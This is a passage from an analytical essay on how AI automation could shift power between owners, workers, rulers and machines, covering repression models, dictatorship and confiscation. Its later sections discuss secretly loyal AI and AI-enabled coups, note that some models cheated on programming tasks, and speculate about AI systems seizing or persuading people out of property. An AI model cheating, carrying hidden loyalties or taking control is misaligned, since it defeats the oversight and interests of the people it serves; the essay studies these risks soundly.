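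Automation could instead make the state more lawful. Soldiers sometimes carry out illegal orders out of fear or hatred of the people in front of them. Robots would feel neither, and their designers could make them refuse any illegal order. They would then serve voters more reliably than soldiers ever have. But someone would have to decide which orders count as illegal, and anyone who could change the robots' software could change which orders they refuse.

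### Revolt

Revolt has been the public's last resort, and AI may already be making it harder. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the purchases reduce unrest. Robots could eventually replace the police who act on its results.

Trammell and Patel think people could rely on their power to destroy instead. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people once got from their work and now have to get from a gym. Similarly, a society might find a deliberate way to keep power widely spread after people stop working.

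Kulveit thinks engineered viruses threaten a state less as it comes to run on machines, because they kill people rather than damage machines. An ordinary person can harm her neighbours much more easily than she can harm a data centre in orbit. If the threat of such an attack did work, rulers would also have a reason to keep fewer people around.

He is right about viruses, but his objection is weaker against a power to stop machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a switch that can shut it down. Citizens without jobs could then do something like go on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous. The switches also wouldn't help much if the state could disable them or arrest anyone who used one. Still, they are a better model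 for popular power than biological blackmail, because they threaten production instead of people's lives.

### The vote

People whose labour nobody needs could still vote. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. These payments need not stop when the group gets bigger.

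The elderly are a good example of what votes can do, since they keep their pensions without being able to strike. But they have advantages that the permanently unemployed might lack. Most of them paid into the system for decades, and the workers who support them have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas owners of robots don't expect to become redundant office workers. The disabled and the destitute are more like the people AI would replace, and governments usually treat them less generously than pensioners.

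Trammell and Ho also explain why owners might keep paying taxes. If one rich citizen cheats, the others keep funding the courts and police who make her pay, partly because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. This arrangement could last indefinitely without requiring anyone to be generous. But Trammell and Ho accept that people may want a stronger guarantee than an agreement owners must keep renewing among themselves. If enough owners stopped paying at once, there might be nobody left to punish them.

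Elections could also continue but have less influence on what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Voters would find it hard to judge such a government, especially if AI systems controlled by the state or the owners also supplied their news. A majority might then keep the legal right to tax owners but never use it.

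Voters might also give up democracy during the transition, before their work had lost all its value. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. But about a quarter of American workers were unemployed that year, and the United States remained a democracy. Mass unemployment is dangerous, but its effect on democracy depends on how well institutions and political parties respond.

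Most of the optimists' replies depend on people or machines carrying out the law, since pensions, taxes and election results have no effect unless someone enforces them. Disrupting production could still put pressure on a government that ignored the law, but nobody has yet designed a safe and reliable way for ordinary people to do it in an automated economy.

Democracies therefore have good reason to decide whom armed machines will obey before the machines replace many soldiers and police. A law could, for example, give courts the power to block their use against citizens and prevent any single office from changing their software alone. The law would be easier to enforce while the government still needed human soldiers, who could refuse to help it break the rules.

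## When would owners choose repression over paying taxes?

Owners who no longer needed workers might still prefer to pay taxes, because police and surveillance cost money too. In *Automation and Repression* (2026), Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr present what they believe is the first economic model of this choice. They conclude that owners will eventually repress workers unless the threat of revolt is weak or force is very expensive.

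Some rich people already see taxes as a way to avoid revolt. The paper quotes an open letter for the 2025 Davos summit in which 100 millionaires told their peers that "it's taxes or pitchforks". In the model, owners can also suppress a revolt by force.

### How a revolt starts

In the model, the economy consists of many tasks that either a worker or a machine can do. Workers live on wages, and owners live on what the machines earn. The government serves the owners as a group. It can reduce the risk of revolt by limiting automation, paying for public services that workers value, or using repression.

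Suppose a worker earns $40,000, and joining a successful revolt would be worth $50,000 to her. If she joins a revolt that fails, she gets nothing. She will join only if she is at least 80 percent sure it will succeed.

Success depends on how many others join. Workers have heard slightly different rumours about how strong the government is, and a worker who is undecided about joining considers every turnout from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. So she can be 80 percent sure of success only if a turnout of 20 percent would be enough. If every level of government strength is equally likely, the government will be that weak 20 percent of the time. Its chance of survival is therefore 80 percent, which is the worker's wage divided by the reward for a successful revolt.

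Automation lowers the government's chance of survival in two ways. It reduces wages, so workers have less to lose by revolting, and it raises the income from capital, which workers would seize if a revolt succeeded. If the wage fell to $20,000 and the reward for a successful revolt rose to $100,000, the government's chance of survival would fall to 20 percent.

Let s be labour's share of national income. Let b be the revolt threat, meaning the reward for a successful revolt as a multiple of capital income per worker. The chance of survival is then

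s / (b(1 − s))

With b at 3.25, it falls from 46 percent to 8 percent as labour's share falls from 60 percent to 20 percent.

If a government that cared only about owners could do nothing except limit automation, it would choose the level of automation that maximised total wages. Owners' expected income is capital income multiplied by the chance of keeping it, and that chance is inversely proportional to capital income. Capital income therefore cancels out, leaving the owners' expected income equal to total wages divided by b.

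Individual firms would automate more than that, because each keeps all the savings from replacing its workers and bears almost none of the added risk of revolt. Rulers have sometimes intervened for this reason. Elizabeth I is said to have turned away the inventor of a knitting machine because it would have taken work from her poor subjects.

### Paying workers not to revolt

Owners would like more automation than this, so the government looks for other ways to prevent a revolt. It can tax all income at a rate t and spend the money on public services, which workers lose if they rebel. Let a be the value that workers place on each dollar of these services, measured in dollars of wages. The owners' expected income, as a share of output, is then

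(1 − t)(s(1 − t) + at) / b

The first factor is the share of their income that owners keep after tax. The rest reflects the government's chance of survival, which rises with the tax as long as workers value the services more than the wages they give up. The owners' preferred tax rate is

t = (a − 2s) / (2a − 2s)

When a is 4, the tax rate is 41 percent if labour receives 60 percent of income, and it approaches 50 percent as labour's share approaches zero. In that limit, the owners' expected income is a × t × (1 − t)/b, which reaches its maximum of a/(4b) of output when t is one half. A lower tax would make them too likely to lose everything, and a higher one would leave them too little income.

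The result holds only if workers value a dollar of spending on public services, such as hospitals, at more than two dollars of wages (a > 2 in the model). A dollar of cash is worth only a dollar to them, so a basic income would be much less effective at preventing revolt.

### Paying for repression

Repression costs a fixed share of output, R, and leaves a small risk of revolt, x. Once owners receive nearly all income, they can expect to keep (1 − x)(1 − R) of output if they repress. This is better for them than paying taxes if

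b > a / (4(1 − x)(1 − R))

In one of the paper's illustrations, a is 4, R is 0.65, x is 0.05 and b is 3.25. The threshold is about 3.01, so the owners repress in the long run. The table shows how they come to do so, assuming for simplicity that output is the same under both policies.

| Labour's share of income | Preferred tax | Chance of survival with the tax | Owners' expected income with the tax | Owners' expected income with repression |
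|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 88% | 33% of output | 5% of output |
| 10% | 49% | 68% | 32% of output | 24% of output |
| Near zero | 50% | 62% | 31% of output | 33% of output |

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the result to automation increasing the redistribution required while the cost of repression stays fixed. In this example, though, the tax rises only from 46 to 50 percent, while the last column changes much more. When labour still receives 30 percent of income, repression would use up nearly everything the owners earn. They come to prefer it mainly because their income grows enough to pay for it.

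In the full model, the government can also choose a different level of automation under each policy. With the paper's figures, it switches to repression when labour's share has fallen to about 9 percent. It then automates nearly all the remaining work, even after this stops raising output, and labour's share drops below 1 percent.

Repression also slows economic growth. In the same illustration, capital grows by about 10 percent per period under redistribution, as long as no revolt succeeds, but by only about 4 percent under repression. The owners accept slower growth because under redistribution they have a 38 percent chance of losing everything.

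These figures are illustrative, not estimates, and 0.33 is only slightly more than 0.31. But owners in the model would choose repression more readily than that small gap suggests. Owners who redistribute eventually pay half of output in tax, so at every threat level the model covers, owners would eventually choose repression if it cost less than about 47 percent of output.

The model leaves out threats so weak that owners could remove them completely with a tax. If b were only 1, a 25 percent tax would give workers services worth as much as a successful revolt, so nobody would have a reason to rebel. Repression would then have to cost less than about 21 percent of output for owners to prefer it. Owners who faced a fairly contented public could therefore keep paying moderate taxes for a long time, even if force became much cheaper.

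In an extension of the model, firms can invent new tasks that need human labour. They invent too few because they ignore how these tasks affect the risk of revolt. The government can correct this, but the new tasks don't change the threshold at which owners choose repression over paying taxes.

A more serious limitation is that the owners in the model are short-sighted. Each generation lives for an instant, and the government considers only the current payoff. The owners therefore accept a 62 percent chance of surviving each period, which gives them less than a 1 percent chance of lasting ten periods, compared with 60 percent under repression. Owners who planned ahead would either repress earlier or pay much more tax. A tax of 81 percent would remove the reason to revolt entirely, but at the paper's saving rate the owners would then invest too little to replace worn-out machines.

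### When workers can vote

Workers in the main model can only revolt. In *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025), workers vote instead, and parties compete for election by promising to limit automation and share its output.

If automation is productive enough to create a large surplus, the winning party allows as much of it as possible and divides the whole surplus among the workers. Any worker could lose their job, but most can expect to end up with more than their old wage. If the surplus is small, the party restricts automation enough to protect skilled workers, including the median voter, and gives nothing to the less skilled workers who remain at risk.

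This supports the case for heavy taxation, but the taxes may not come early. Early AI may be good enough to replace some workers but not productive enough to fund generous compensation. During that period, the median voter would have her own job to protect and little reason to share with people who had lost theirs.

In Roy and Saha's model, voters can take the whole surplus because the election result is final. Acemoglu and colleagues use another extension of their own model to consider what happens if owners can overthrow the democracy. Workers are the majority and choose the highest tax the government can collect. That tax is limited because owners can hide their money or move it abroad.

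Suppose the tax limit is 75 percent, and overthrowing democracy and repressing workers would again cost 65 percent of output. If capital's share of income is 70 percent, the owners keep 17.5 percent of output under democracy. A coup would leave them only 5 percent, so they put up with the tax. If capital's share rises to 95 percent, they keep about 24 percent under democracy but would keep 30 percent after a coup, or 28.5 percent allowing for the risk of revolt. As capital accumulates and machines take over more work, a tax that owners used to tolerate gives them a reason to end democracy.

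In the long run, a coup pays if the majority can impose a tax above

1 − (1 − x)(1 − R)

With the paper's figures, owners would choose repression once taxes rose above about 67 percent. If repression cost 40 percent of output, that threshold would be 43 percent. At a cost of 20 percent it would be 24 percent, and at a cost of 5 percent only about 10 percent, less than most rich democracies collect now.

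As in Boix's theory, democracy is safest when voters can't take much from owners. AI may reduce the economic damage done by high taxes, but if it also makes repression cheaper, it lowers the highest tax owners will tolerate. The democracy Roy and Saha describe would be the most vulnerable because it distributes everything.

The danger may be smaller than the model suggests. Its voters always choose the highest possible tax, regardless of the risk of a coup. Real voters might settle for 40 percent if they thought that 70 percent would bring down the government, though this would prevent a coup only if owners believed that the next majority would be as moderate. The extension also assumes that overthrowing a democracy costs owners no more than running an existing police state. In a country with loyal soldiers and independent courts, a coup could be much more expensive.

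Lobbying and campaign contributions may also give owners a cheaper way to keep taxes down. Acemoglu and colleagues mention them as possible substitutes for a coup but leave them out of their model. Opponents of California's billionaire tax helped defeat it by spending less than 1 percent of what it would have raised. As long as owners can keep taxes down at that price, they have little reason to pay for a coup.

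Historical evidence only loosely supports the idea that capital accumulation favours repression. The paper describes how the Mexican state used force when miners feared that machines would replace them, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. The United States had far more capital than Mexico, so these two cases count against the idea. But American miners could vote, and the country still needed them to dig coal.

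### Is repression getting cheaper?

The model treats R as constant, but Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to reduce it. The best evidence comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest with facial-recognition purchases by the police and other government agencies. MIT News reports that the study used data on 9,267 incidents and almost 3 million government contracts.

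When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Showing that facial recognition reduces unrest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by studying weather that makes unrest more likely, particularly when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. They found that such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI systems bought by other government agencies had no such effect, so the result doesn't just reflect some places having more modern governments.

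Police agencies that bought more of this technology later hired fewer officers, and more of their new staff did skilled desk work. This is the most direct evidence that AI can replace some of the labour that repression requires. But Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI yet.

Police spending on AI may also help fund better tools for repression. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, AI firms had produced nearly 50 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys these systems can therefore make repression cheaper in other countries too.

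African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study which found that at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion in total on AI-enabled surveillance of cities, often with equipment or loans from China. That is well under 1 percent of these countries' combined output in a single year, far below the 65 percent in the paper's illustration.

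But surveillance systems are only one part of the cost of repression, and they don't guarantee that it will work. Kenya had spent $219 million on them, according to the same study, but in June 2024 huge protests forced its president to abandon a bill to raise taxes.

#### People still do much of the work

Cameras alone seem to do little to prevent protests. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in China and compared their locations with the sites of 136,330 protests. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the densest clusters of cameras, but some protests may just have moved a few streets away. Cities with more cameras didn't reliably have fewer protests overall.

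Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where there were also many cameras. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the technology prevented protests, but it fits the results of Beraja and colleagues.

Repression still requires people to visit organisers in person. Research on China published by the SSRC, an American social science council, found that complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where more human surveillance agents worked, while additional cameras had no such effect. The agents know their neighbourhoods, listen to people's worries and promise to help, and they lose points in their performance reviews if they fail to settle a complaint.

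These agents don't fit the model, in which a government either represses or redistributes and gains nothing from combining the two. Much of what they do is small-scale redistribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention that Brazil responded to land protests in the 1990s with both force and concessions. Owners may therefore never have to choose between taxes and repression. They could pay a modest tax, which would keep most people content, and use AI against the few who were still willing to organise.

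Governments that rely on agents also have to make sure those agents do their jobs. The sociologist Han Zhang, whose work is summarised in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), argues that this used to be difficult because rulers couldn't see whether local police were patrolling and reporting. Digital systems now let rulers watch the police as well as the public. AI could therefore make repression cheaper well before robots replace the police, by helping governments get more work out of the same officers.

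Mistakes also make repression less attractive. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. If a country of 50 million people flags 1 percent of its harmless citizens by mistake, it harasses about half a million people who had no plans to protest, and some of them may start. If it flags fewer people, it misses more real organisers. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error, but a government that used it to take more from its citizens would also give more of them a reason to resist.

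The assumption that repression has a fixed cost is questionable, because people who have lost their jobs but still have decent public services are probably easier to hold down than people who have nothing. If this cost, R, rose as workers became poorer, automation would favour repression less than it does in the model. Fully automated police would weaken this objection, because doubling their number would mostly mean building more machines.

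### Do owners need customers?

The government in the model acts for owners as if they all wanted the same thing. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, shows that only some owners would want redistribution, contrary to the popular argument that they all would because nobody can sell anything to people without money.

In his model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities such as bread and moving on to luxuries such as holidays. AI replaces skilled workers, so the middle class disappears and everyone earns the same unskilled wage. Owners hold all the political power.

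Suppose each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make. A worker who earns $100 buys the first ten goods on the list, so the owner who makes the twelfth has no customers. If the government taxes profits at one third and gives the money to workers, each receives $20 and can buy twelve goods.

| | No tax | Tax of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's income | $100 | $120 |
| Goods she buys | 10 | 12 |
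| After-tax profit for each maker of the first ten goods | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| After-tax profit for the makers of goods 11 and 12 | $0 | $3.33 |
| Total after-tax profit | $50 | $40 |

(Profits are per worker.) The owner who makes the twelfth good would impose this tax if he alone decided policy. The makers of bread want no tax, since people will buy bread anyway.

If owners influence policy by lobbying, Saint-Paul finds that the tax falls to zero. The makers of necessities lose about $17 per worker from it, while the other two groups gain less than $7 and so can be outbid. If the makers of necessities expect popular pressure to force high taxes on them after AI arrives, they may try to block AI instead. Luxury makers may also want to block it if the government can't collect enough tax to give them customers, because the old technology at least requires firms to pay a skilled middle class.

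The model is of limited use here because it assumes that unskilled work still pays a wage and that owners keep all the savings from AI instead of cutting prices. With full automation, people might earn no wages, and then even bread makers would lose their customers.

The need for customers wouldn't give owners as a group a reason to pay taxes. If an owner gives a man $10 and he spends it on her bread, she gets her $10 back but has less bread. She would do better to make something that she or other owners want. The need for customers may help sustain taxes during the transition, while many large fortunes depend on selling to the middle class, but it would do little to sustain them after that.

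Conflicts of interest among owners could make repression harder to organise. Owners who sell holidays and cars would lose from a coup that impoverished their customers, so they might side with the voters. Each owner would also prefer to let the others pay for the coup. The model avoids both problems by assuming that the government already acts in the owners' interests.

### How much would owners lose in a revolt?

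Owners in the model are willing to spend most of their income on repression partly because they would permanently lose everything in a successful revolt. Many real conflicts end in a settlement. If the owners in the paper's example expected to keep more than about 7 percent of output after losing a revolt, they would be better off paying the 50 percent tax. Constitutional limits on confiscation might therefore protect workers as well as owners, because owners with less to lose from a revolt have less reason to spend money on repression.

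Owners would also need their property to be safe from the people who carry out the repression. In the illustration, paying taxes is the better choice if repression brings an additional risk of about 7.5 percent that the government's own forces would seize the owners' wealth.

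## Would a dictatorship protect the rich or take their wealth?

If AI meant that voters no longer needed owners, a dictator wouldn't need them either. He could take their shares without interrupting production, and he wouldn't have to win an election or a court case first. The counterargument to heavy taxation therefore depends on the doubtful assumption that the rich would be safe under a dictatorship backed by AI.

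Three outcomes are possible once voters have lost control. Owners might rule through a government that serves them, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of repression. A ruler might dominate the owners and let them keep their wealth only while it suited him. Or AI systems might control everything, leaving rulers, owners and ordinary people about equally powerless.

Borretti expects a ruler to dominate the owners for a while, until AI systems displace the ruler. He accepts that confiscation wouldn't happen if the rich controlled the state, but he doubts that they have that much power, since owners such as Sam Altman command no troops. States don't let companies own fighter jets or nuclear weapons, and he expects that they won't let them own autonomous weapons either.

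### The people a ruler can't do without

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists argue in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that every ruler, even a dictator, needs a winning coalition, the people whose support keeps him in office. In their theory, he recruits this coalition from a larger group called the selectorate, and has to give each supporter a little more than that person could expect from switching to a rival.

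Let R be the money a ruler can hand out, W the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A rival could offer each member of a new coalition at most R/W. But a supporter who switches sides has only a W/S chance of a place in that coalition, so switching is worth R/S on average. The ruler pays slightly more than that to each supporter and keeps nearly R(1 − W/S) for himself. With $100 billion a year to hand out, the (invented) figures look like this:

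| Supporters the ruler needs | People who could fill those places | Pay per supporter | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $1 million | $99 billion |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $50 million | $50 billion |
| 10 | 20 | $5 billion | $50 billion |

A dictator pays supporters more when they are harder to replace. Rich owners do well under a dictator who needs their banks, newspapers or factories and can't easily find other people to run them. If AI could run all of these, the dictator could drop the owners from his coalition.

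The last row shows what might happen if a ruler needed only the few people who could operate or change his AI systems. Those people would become extremely rich, but they might be engineers and security officials rather than today's shareholders, so a dictatorship could have a very rich elite and still ruin most of the people who are rich now.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that supporters of dictators often have their own sources of power, such as seniority or professional competence, and don't lose everything when the ruler falls. That gives them more security than the theory implies. AI could reduce that security, because a ruler has less need for competent supporters when machines are more competent than they are.

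Dictators also have a selfish reason for restraint, which the economist Mancur Olson explained with a story about bandits. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who settles there takes only a regular share because he wants the villagers to plant again next year. If machines did the planting, he could take all the land and still expect a harvest.

### Why kings broke their promises

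A ruler could promise to leave the rich alone. North and Weingast (1989) write in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a ruler can make such a promise believable by building a reputation for keeping his word or by accepting rules he has no power to break. They think reputation has rarely been enough, because a ruler who is short of money or fighting for survival cares too little about the future.

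England's Stuart kings had this problem. In 1604 and 1605 James I raised £111,891 in forced loans, nominally for a year, and he still owed more than £20,000 of it at the end of 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could change the terms of its agreements only with the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth. Lenders came to trust the government much more, and its borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

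Historians dispute how much of this was due to the revolution of 1688. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012), critics argue that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply after it. Cox credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

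On either account, Parliament had influence partly because the Crown needed money. In the 1630s, Charles I collected customs revenue without Parliament's consent and came close to living on it, which would have let him avoid calling Parliament. A large income from AI could let a ruler do what Charles wanted and govern without asking a parliament for money.

North and Weingast also mention an older and more worrying precedent. Medieval kings mostly repaid their lenders, but several broke their word when a second, usually larger source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. These lenders were as rich as before, but they lost their protection once the king could replace them.

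Fear of the state can lead rich people to support democracy. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that newly rich groups have often pushed for democracy because an autocrat could take their property and they had no say in how he governed. Ansell and Samuels think these groups have often feared the ruler more than the poor, whereas in Boix's theory the rich fear democracy because the poor will tax them.

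The owners of AI companies are newly rich and have no army, so under this theory they have good reason to defend democracy, even one that taxes them. But they would need to do so while they still had bargaining power.

### Land reform under dictators

The political scientist Michael Albertus used land reform in Latin America to test whether landowners are safer under dictatorship. In *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, he found that between 1951 and 1990 autocracies took an average of 1.9 percent of cultivable land a year from private owners, while democracies took 0.9 percent. Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru each redistributed significantly more under autocracy, and no country redistributed significantly more under democracy.

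He also estimated the chance of what he calls extreme redistribution, in which a government takes at least 3 percent of cultivable land in one year. For an otherwise typical country, the chance that this would start within five years was 24 percent under autocracy and 6 percent under democracy.

Landowners could overthrow democracies that took too much, which may explain part of the difference. The two largest democratic land reforms, in Guatemala and Chile, ended in military coups that returned much of the land. So these figures don't show that voters were content to let landowners keep their land.

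A coup was a gamble, however, because dictators varied more than elected governments. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and the Somoza family in Nicaragua drew support from the existing elite and protected it, while other dictators destroyed theirs. Suppose owners keep 50 percent of their income in a democracy, 90 percent under a friendly dictator and nothing under a hostile one. They gain on average from a coup only if the chance of a friendly dictator is above about 56 percent, and anyone afraid of ruin would want better odds. Albertus thinks this uncertainty has led Latin American elites to accept democracy, and has also led voters to keep their demands moderate so that elites continue to accept it.

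#### Peru's generals

Peru is Albertus's most detailed case. In 1961, the largest 1 percent of landowners held 80 percent of private land. The army had long protected them, but in 1968 a group of officers seized power and then began taking their land. In *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution Under Autocracy* (2015), Albertus counts about 15,000 properties that the military government took by 1980, amounting to 45 percent of all agricultural land.

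The generals took the most land where the landed elite was strongest, not where the poor were poorest or where guerrillas had been most active. Albertus argues that this was because the landowners were the generals' rivals. The landowners had interfered with the army's budget and training and used their newspapers to pressure military rulers. With the landowners gone, the army doubled in size and its funding more than quintupled.

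The landowners also failed to unite. The government capped the size of estates and lowered the cap over time, so owners just below it had little reason to defend those above it until the cap fell below the size of their own estates. A ruler could take AI fortunes the same way, starting with the few largest.

Albertus found large expropriations under autocracy in 12 of 18 Latin American countries between 1935 and 2008. The rulers responsible stayed in power for a median of 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all autocrats in the region. He thinks expropriation helped them keep power by removing rivals and by proving to their supporters that they wouldn't make a deal with the old elite. That may be true, but the comparison can't prove it, because rulers who last longer also have more time to expropriate.

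This evidence is a problem for theories in which dictators act for the rich, including Acemoglu and colleagues' model. But the public may gain less than the word "redistribution" suggests. In Peru, most of the land went to workers on the seized estates, who were best able to organise against the government, and the landless poor got almost nothing. Davies, Mehlum and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* that an autocrat may also give seized land to members of the elite to strengthen their loyalty, and that this is more likely to increase inequality where land is already unequally divided.

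### Yukos, the Ritz-Carlton and Ant Group

Rulers in three countries have moved against very rich people this century, even though those countries' economies still needed private business.

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia, with a fortune of about $15 billion. Vladimir Putin had signaled that businessmen could keep what they had acquired in the 1990s if they stayed out of politics, but Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties. Security agents arrested him that October, and he spent ten years in prison. After the arrest, the tax authorities demanded more than $27 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main oil-producing subsidiary for about $9.4 billion to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days.

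In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh and accused them of corruption. The government later said it had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses, and settled with 87. It valued the property, shares and cash it recovered at more than $100 billion, a figure that outsiders couldn't check. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, who had a fortune of about $17 billion, reached an undisclosed settlement and went home after nearly three months.

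China's government took control of Ant Group away from Jack Ma but left him most of his money. In October 2020 Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant, his payments and lending company, was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares at a valuation of more than $300 billion. Regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was due to begin. They had a real complaint, since Ant arranged huge amounts of consumer lending but kept only about 2 percent of the loans on its own books. By 2023 Ma had given up control, and his voting rights had fallen from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. Ant bought back shares that year at a valuation of about $79 billion.

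Most rich Russians, Saudis and Chinese kept their fortunes. Staying out of politics and paying when the ruler asked clearly helped. Being useful to the ruler also helped. In February 2025, when China's government wanted private firms to invest more, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

Confiscation also hurt the rulers. Growth in Russian oil output fell from about 9 percent in 2004 to about 2 percent in 2005. Ageing fields and higher taxes contributed, and the attack on Yukos probably did too. AI would reduce this kind of damage, so owners would lose some of the protection they get from being useful. They could still offer obedience, but that wouldn't set them apart from anyone else.

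Wealth held abroad is safer from the ruler at home, but foreign governments can freeze it, as Western countries did in 2022 with the yachts, houses and bank accounts of many rich Russians. Foreign courts can't always help owners recover what a ruler takes. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

Some private property would probably survive under an AI-backed ruler, because the people around him would want to own things and be sure that he wouldn't take them back. A ruler with more wealth than he could use might also leave the old rich alone because they were harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a small group kept control of AI, it would probably redistribute something to everyone else while making sure it stayed in control. Owners might then live very comfortably, but on the same terms as everyone else.

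### Whom would the machines obey?

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and this has protected property as well as elections. To seize a company, rulers have needed the cooperation of police, judges and managers, just as coup plotters have needed the support of part of the army.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power because far fewer people would have to cooperate. The group might be a head of state and a few aides, military officers, or the leaders of an AI company. Davidson and his coauthors worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems trained to be secretly loyal to someone, and one group having much more capable AI than anybody else.

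They therefore recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems so that they can keep each other in check. Hadshar also told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that power could gradually become just as concentrated without a coup, as economic inequality rises and people become less able to understand what is going on.

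Even a coup by the head of an AI company would put only one owner, or a handful of them, in charge of all the rest, because hardly any capital owners control an AI system. An heir with $50 million in index funds, a car dealer and a landlord would be as much at the mercy of the company's chief executive as they would be of a general.

Control therefore depends partly on the chain of command that developers write into their models. Alexander wanted someone in government to check whether models put their parent company or the government first, and he points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that the company and the government will always each want the models' obedience. He doubts that companies would tell AI systems to follow their own moral judgement instead, and thinks this could be dangerous because nobody can be sure how good that judgement is.

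Models that put either the company or the government first would not reliably protect owners. If they put the company first, its leaders could defy a tax law or do worse. If they put the government first, a president could use them to confiscate property, unless their instructions also required them to respect courts and the constitution. Both a majority that wanted to tax owners and owners who feared a dictator would be better off with models that obeyed lawful orders and refused unlawful ones, whoever gave them.

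Alexander has also argued that a chief executive would find it hard to make a company's models secretly loyal to himself. He would have to find willing and extremely competent people to replace the staff who train the models to behave, change every important model over several months, and hope that nobody told the government. He would also need a decisive lead over every other company and country.

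Sceptics reply that someone who made an AI model loyal to himself might not need to keep it secret, if he could persuade colleagues that the change was harmless. They add that a company's staff might cooperate more readily against outsiders than against one another. Written rules may not be enough, because models don't always follow them. Some have cheated on programming tasks, for example, although their developers wanted them to be honest. Secret loyalty seems hard to arrange while many people work on each model and could report it. It would become easier if AI systems did most of that work.

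### Would any human keep their property?

The research on dictators assumes that a person is in charge. Borretti doubts this would last. He argues that people would be the slowest part of any government that ran on AI, since they need sleep and have only a fraction of the information the machines have. In a war, a state that waited for its president to wake up would lose to one that didn't. States would therefore hand over more decisions to AI until their leaders had only a ceremonial role.

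This argument is more convincing for missile defence than for property law. A government could let AI systems respond to attacks within seconds and still leave decisions about taxes and ownership to people, who could take months to make them. But the government would be relying on systems that had enough force to overrule it.

Owning AI shares would then offer little security. Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes fun of people who realise that their labour will lose its value but still trust that private property will always be "sacred and human". A share is a claim that somebody else has to enforce. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had more force. AI systems might not even need to break the law to take property, because a system much cleverer than its owner could persuade her to sign it away.

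Mowshowitz thinks it is unwise to expect property rights to survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people. A separate argument is that even well-meaning AI might not preserve them, because a system that cared about everyone equally would have no obvious reason to defend the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

Alexander considers the survival of existing wealth one of several real possibilities. If developers succeed in making AI systems follow their instructions, they will probably give them instructions like those a company gives a good employee, including to obey the law, which protects property. Politicians and company leaders are mostly rich, and nobody may have time to design a different system during a rushed transition, so money could keep its value simply because nobody abolished it.

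#### Could AI systems want property law?

Another reply is that human property could be safe even if AI systems didn't obey people. AI systems that traded with each other would need to know who owned what, and they might prefer courts to constant fighting. Guive Assadi, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, suggests giving AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. An AI system that seized human property would then weaken the rules that protected its own.

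Property law can protect some groups and not others, which weakens this reply. When Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews, the Italian merchants kept dealing with him. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems could likewise agree to respect each other's property while taking people's, and he notes that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often been treated this way. A shared legal system would be safer for people if AI systems couldn't easily separate human claims from their own, for example because people and AI systems held shares in the same companies. Even then, AI systems that could cooperate well enough to run an economy could probably work out who owned which shares.

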